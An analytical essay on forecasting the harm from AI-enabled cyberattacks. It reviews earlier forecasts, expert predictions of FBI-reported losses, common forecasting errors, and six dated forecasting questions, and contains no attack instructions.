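In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus a much narrower question, whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. Their Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, was 0.0001, where 0 is perfect. A 10% forecast would have scored 0.01, which is also excellent. One rare event that didn't happen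 can't show which forecast was closer to the true risk.

#### Forecasts still open

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" in that period (about 25% to 35% on the same scale). No publicly known attack clearly contradicts this. JadePuffer's attack was neither fully automated nor advanced. But agents have now done something similar in Zero Energy without human help, so that estimate looks too low for 2027. "Advanced" has no agreed definition, so two people could read the same incident report and score the forecast differently.

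In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC tells all organizations that progress in AI has changed their risks. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the agency considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier, which would include its own, likely to be out of date.

In May 2025, the NCSC also saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defense by 2027. It therefore expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that don't, which bears directly on understaffed defenders. The two sides match the two groups in the table above, but the NCSC gave no numbers for either.

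The most useful open forecast is of the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts to predict these losses. The table gives their median answers. For comparison, the last column assumes that losses keep growing at the same rate as from 2022 to 2025, when they roughly doubled from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion.

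| Losses reported to the FBI | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | If the 2022–2025 trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expects smaller losses in 2031 than the old trend implies. Some experts may expect defenders to catch up, or may be reluctant to extrapolate repeated doublings. The experts still considered the higher number possible, giving a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in losses by 2031 if progress is rapid.

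These losses are also weak evidence about coding agents in particular. Many of the forecasters expected deception, through deepfakes and personalized messages, to drive the growth. The FBI's total includes scams that patching software would not prevent, such as a pensioner sending money to someone using a cloned voice.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to read harm directly from a benchmark score. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, but that doesn't mean break-ins will rise as sharply. An improvement in the skill a benchmark measures affects at most one or two of the four factors, and only if lack of that skill was holding attackers back. Sanabria wrote in September that zero-day attacks hadn't increased, and guessed that criminals were still doing well enough with flaws that were years old. If so, agents that find new flaws would add few attacks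 until the old ones run out.

Forecasters also tend to ignore how long people take to adopt new tools. Attackers seem to need a few months, since Artex came out in July and the NCSC saw attacks rise from September. Defenders are slower. In mid-2025, just over a quarter of ISC2's respondents said their organizations had built AI into security operations.

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers start using a new model six months after its release and defenders after 18 months, so defenders are always a year behind. If the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every eight months, the attackers' agents can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the defenders' agents can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they can handle tasks 5.9 times as long. Faster progress therefore hurts slow adopters even if both sides eventually get the same models, and the gap closes only when progress slows or defenders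 adopt sooner. But extrapolating from the first months after a release is a mistake, because by then attackers have adopted the new model and most defenders haven't.

Forecasts that treat attacks as independent underestimate how bad a year can get. Suppose each of 10,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. If the break-ins are unrelated, the number of hospitals hit each year averages 100 and is nearly always between 80 and 120. Now suppose instead that all the hospitals use the same records program, and the only risk is a 1% chance each year that a criminal exploits a flaw in it everywhere at once. The average is still 100, but all 10,000 hospitals are hit in one year out of 100 and none are hit in the other 99.

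If 10,000 hospitals share the same software, a forecaster would learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about the risk of an attack that hits them all. An insurer that based its prices on average yearly losses would go bankrupt after the year of such an attack, and there would be far too few specialists to help every hospital recover. Shared software also helps defenders, because one automatic update can protect all 10,000 hospitals.

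Finally, a forecast shouldn't assume that the number of attackers or defenders stays fixed. In the first example, attackers averaged two successes each before agents and five afterward. Success like that would attract more attackers, so 3,000 is probably too low. If defenders then cut the success rate to 0.13%, the average attacker would succeed less than once a year. Many would presumably give up, and the total would fall below 2,000.

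The number of defenders also changes. US employers advertised about a quarter fewer security jobs in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and a wave of attacks could quickly reverse that. Agents might also let one provider's staff protect many more hospitals, or managers might dismiss analysts because of them. Forecasters can assume either outcome but should state which.

### Six questions with dates

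A good forecasting question needs a source that can settle it. The background to one question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site cites a survey in which half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organizations said they had faced an "AI-powered attack" in the past year. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so another such survey would do little to settle a forecasting question. Public data on cyberattacks have long been scarce, and *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes an 18-month forecasting project meant partly to produce more.

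The following questions use series that somebody already publishes. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, chosen so that either answer would be informative.

- Will the FBI report more than $28 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026? Its annual report usually appears in April, so June 30, 2027 is a safe deadline. The threshold is halfway between the experts' two medians. A yes would suggest that criminals are gaining faster than the old trend, though mostly through fraud. A no would suggest that the fall's attacks were cheap to recover from, or that they mainly hit organizations outside the United States.

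- Will Japan's privacy regulator count more than 6,000 reports of unauthorized access for the year ending March 31, 2027? The deadline is September 30, 2027, to allow for publication. There were 2,094 reports by October 16. At September's pace the year would end near 3,800, and at early October's pace near 10,700. A yes would mean that attackers kept up a much higher rate for months. A no would make it more likely that a few breached providers caused the October jump.

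- Will VulnCheck count more than 300 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2027? It counted about 200 in the first half of 2026, and its next report should be out by September 30, 2027. A yes would suggest that tools for turning patches into exploits have spread, which is worst for organizations that install patches slowly. A no, after another year of rapid growth in CVEs, would mean that attackers are still held back by something other than the skill of writing exploits.

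- Will Verizon's 2027 report find that organizations fully remediated more than 26% of KEV vulnerabilities? The deadline is June 30, 2027. A yes would be the first sign that defenders are installing fixes faster than the load grows. A no would mean that better discovery and repair still aren't reaching many machines, especially if Qualys's backlog at day 28 grows again.

- Will AISI report by September 30, 2027 that an open-weight model has solved Zero Energy? AISI has so far published results for three OpenAI models and plans to test those of other companies. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months points to an open model between January and April. A yes would mean that anyone with rented computers can attack a fairly well-secured network without safeguards, as long as nobody is watching it. A no would give well-staffed defenders longer to prepare but wouldn't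 help the hospital much. If AISI tests no open model on the range, the question is void.

- Will more than 40% of British businesses have a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, according to the government survey published in 2028? The figure in the edition that Murphy and Stone cite was 32%, and the deadline is December 31, 2028. Most businesses are small, so this mainly measures organizations like the hospital. A yes would suggest that understaffed organizations are responding to the attacks of 2026, with or without agents. A no would mean that the organizations most exposed to cheap attacks have changed little in two years, though some may have moved to suppliers that install updates for them.
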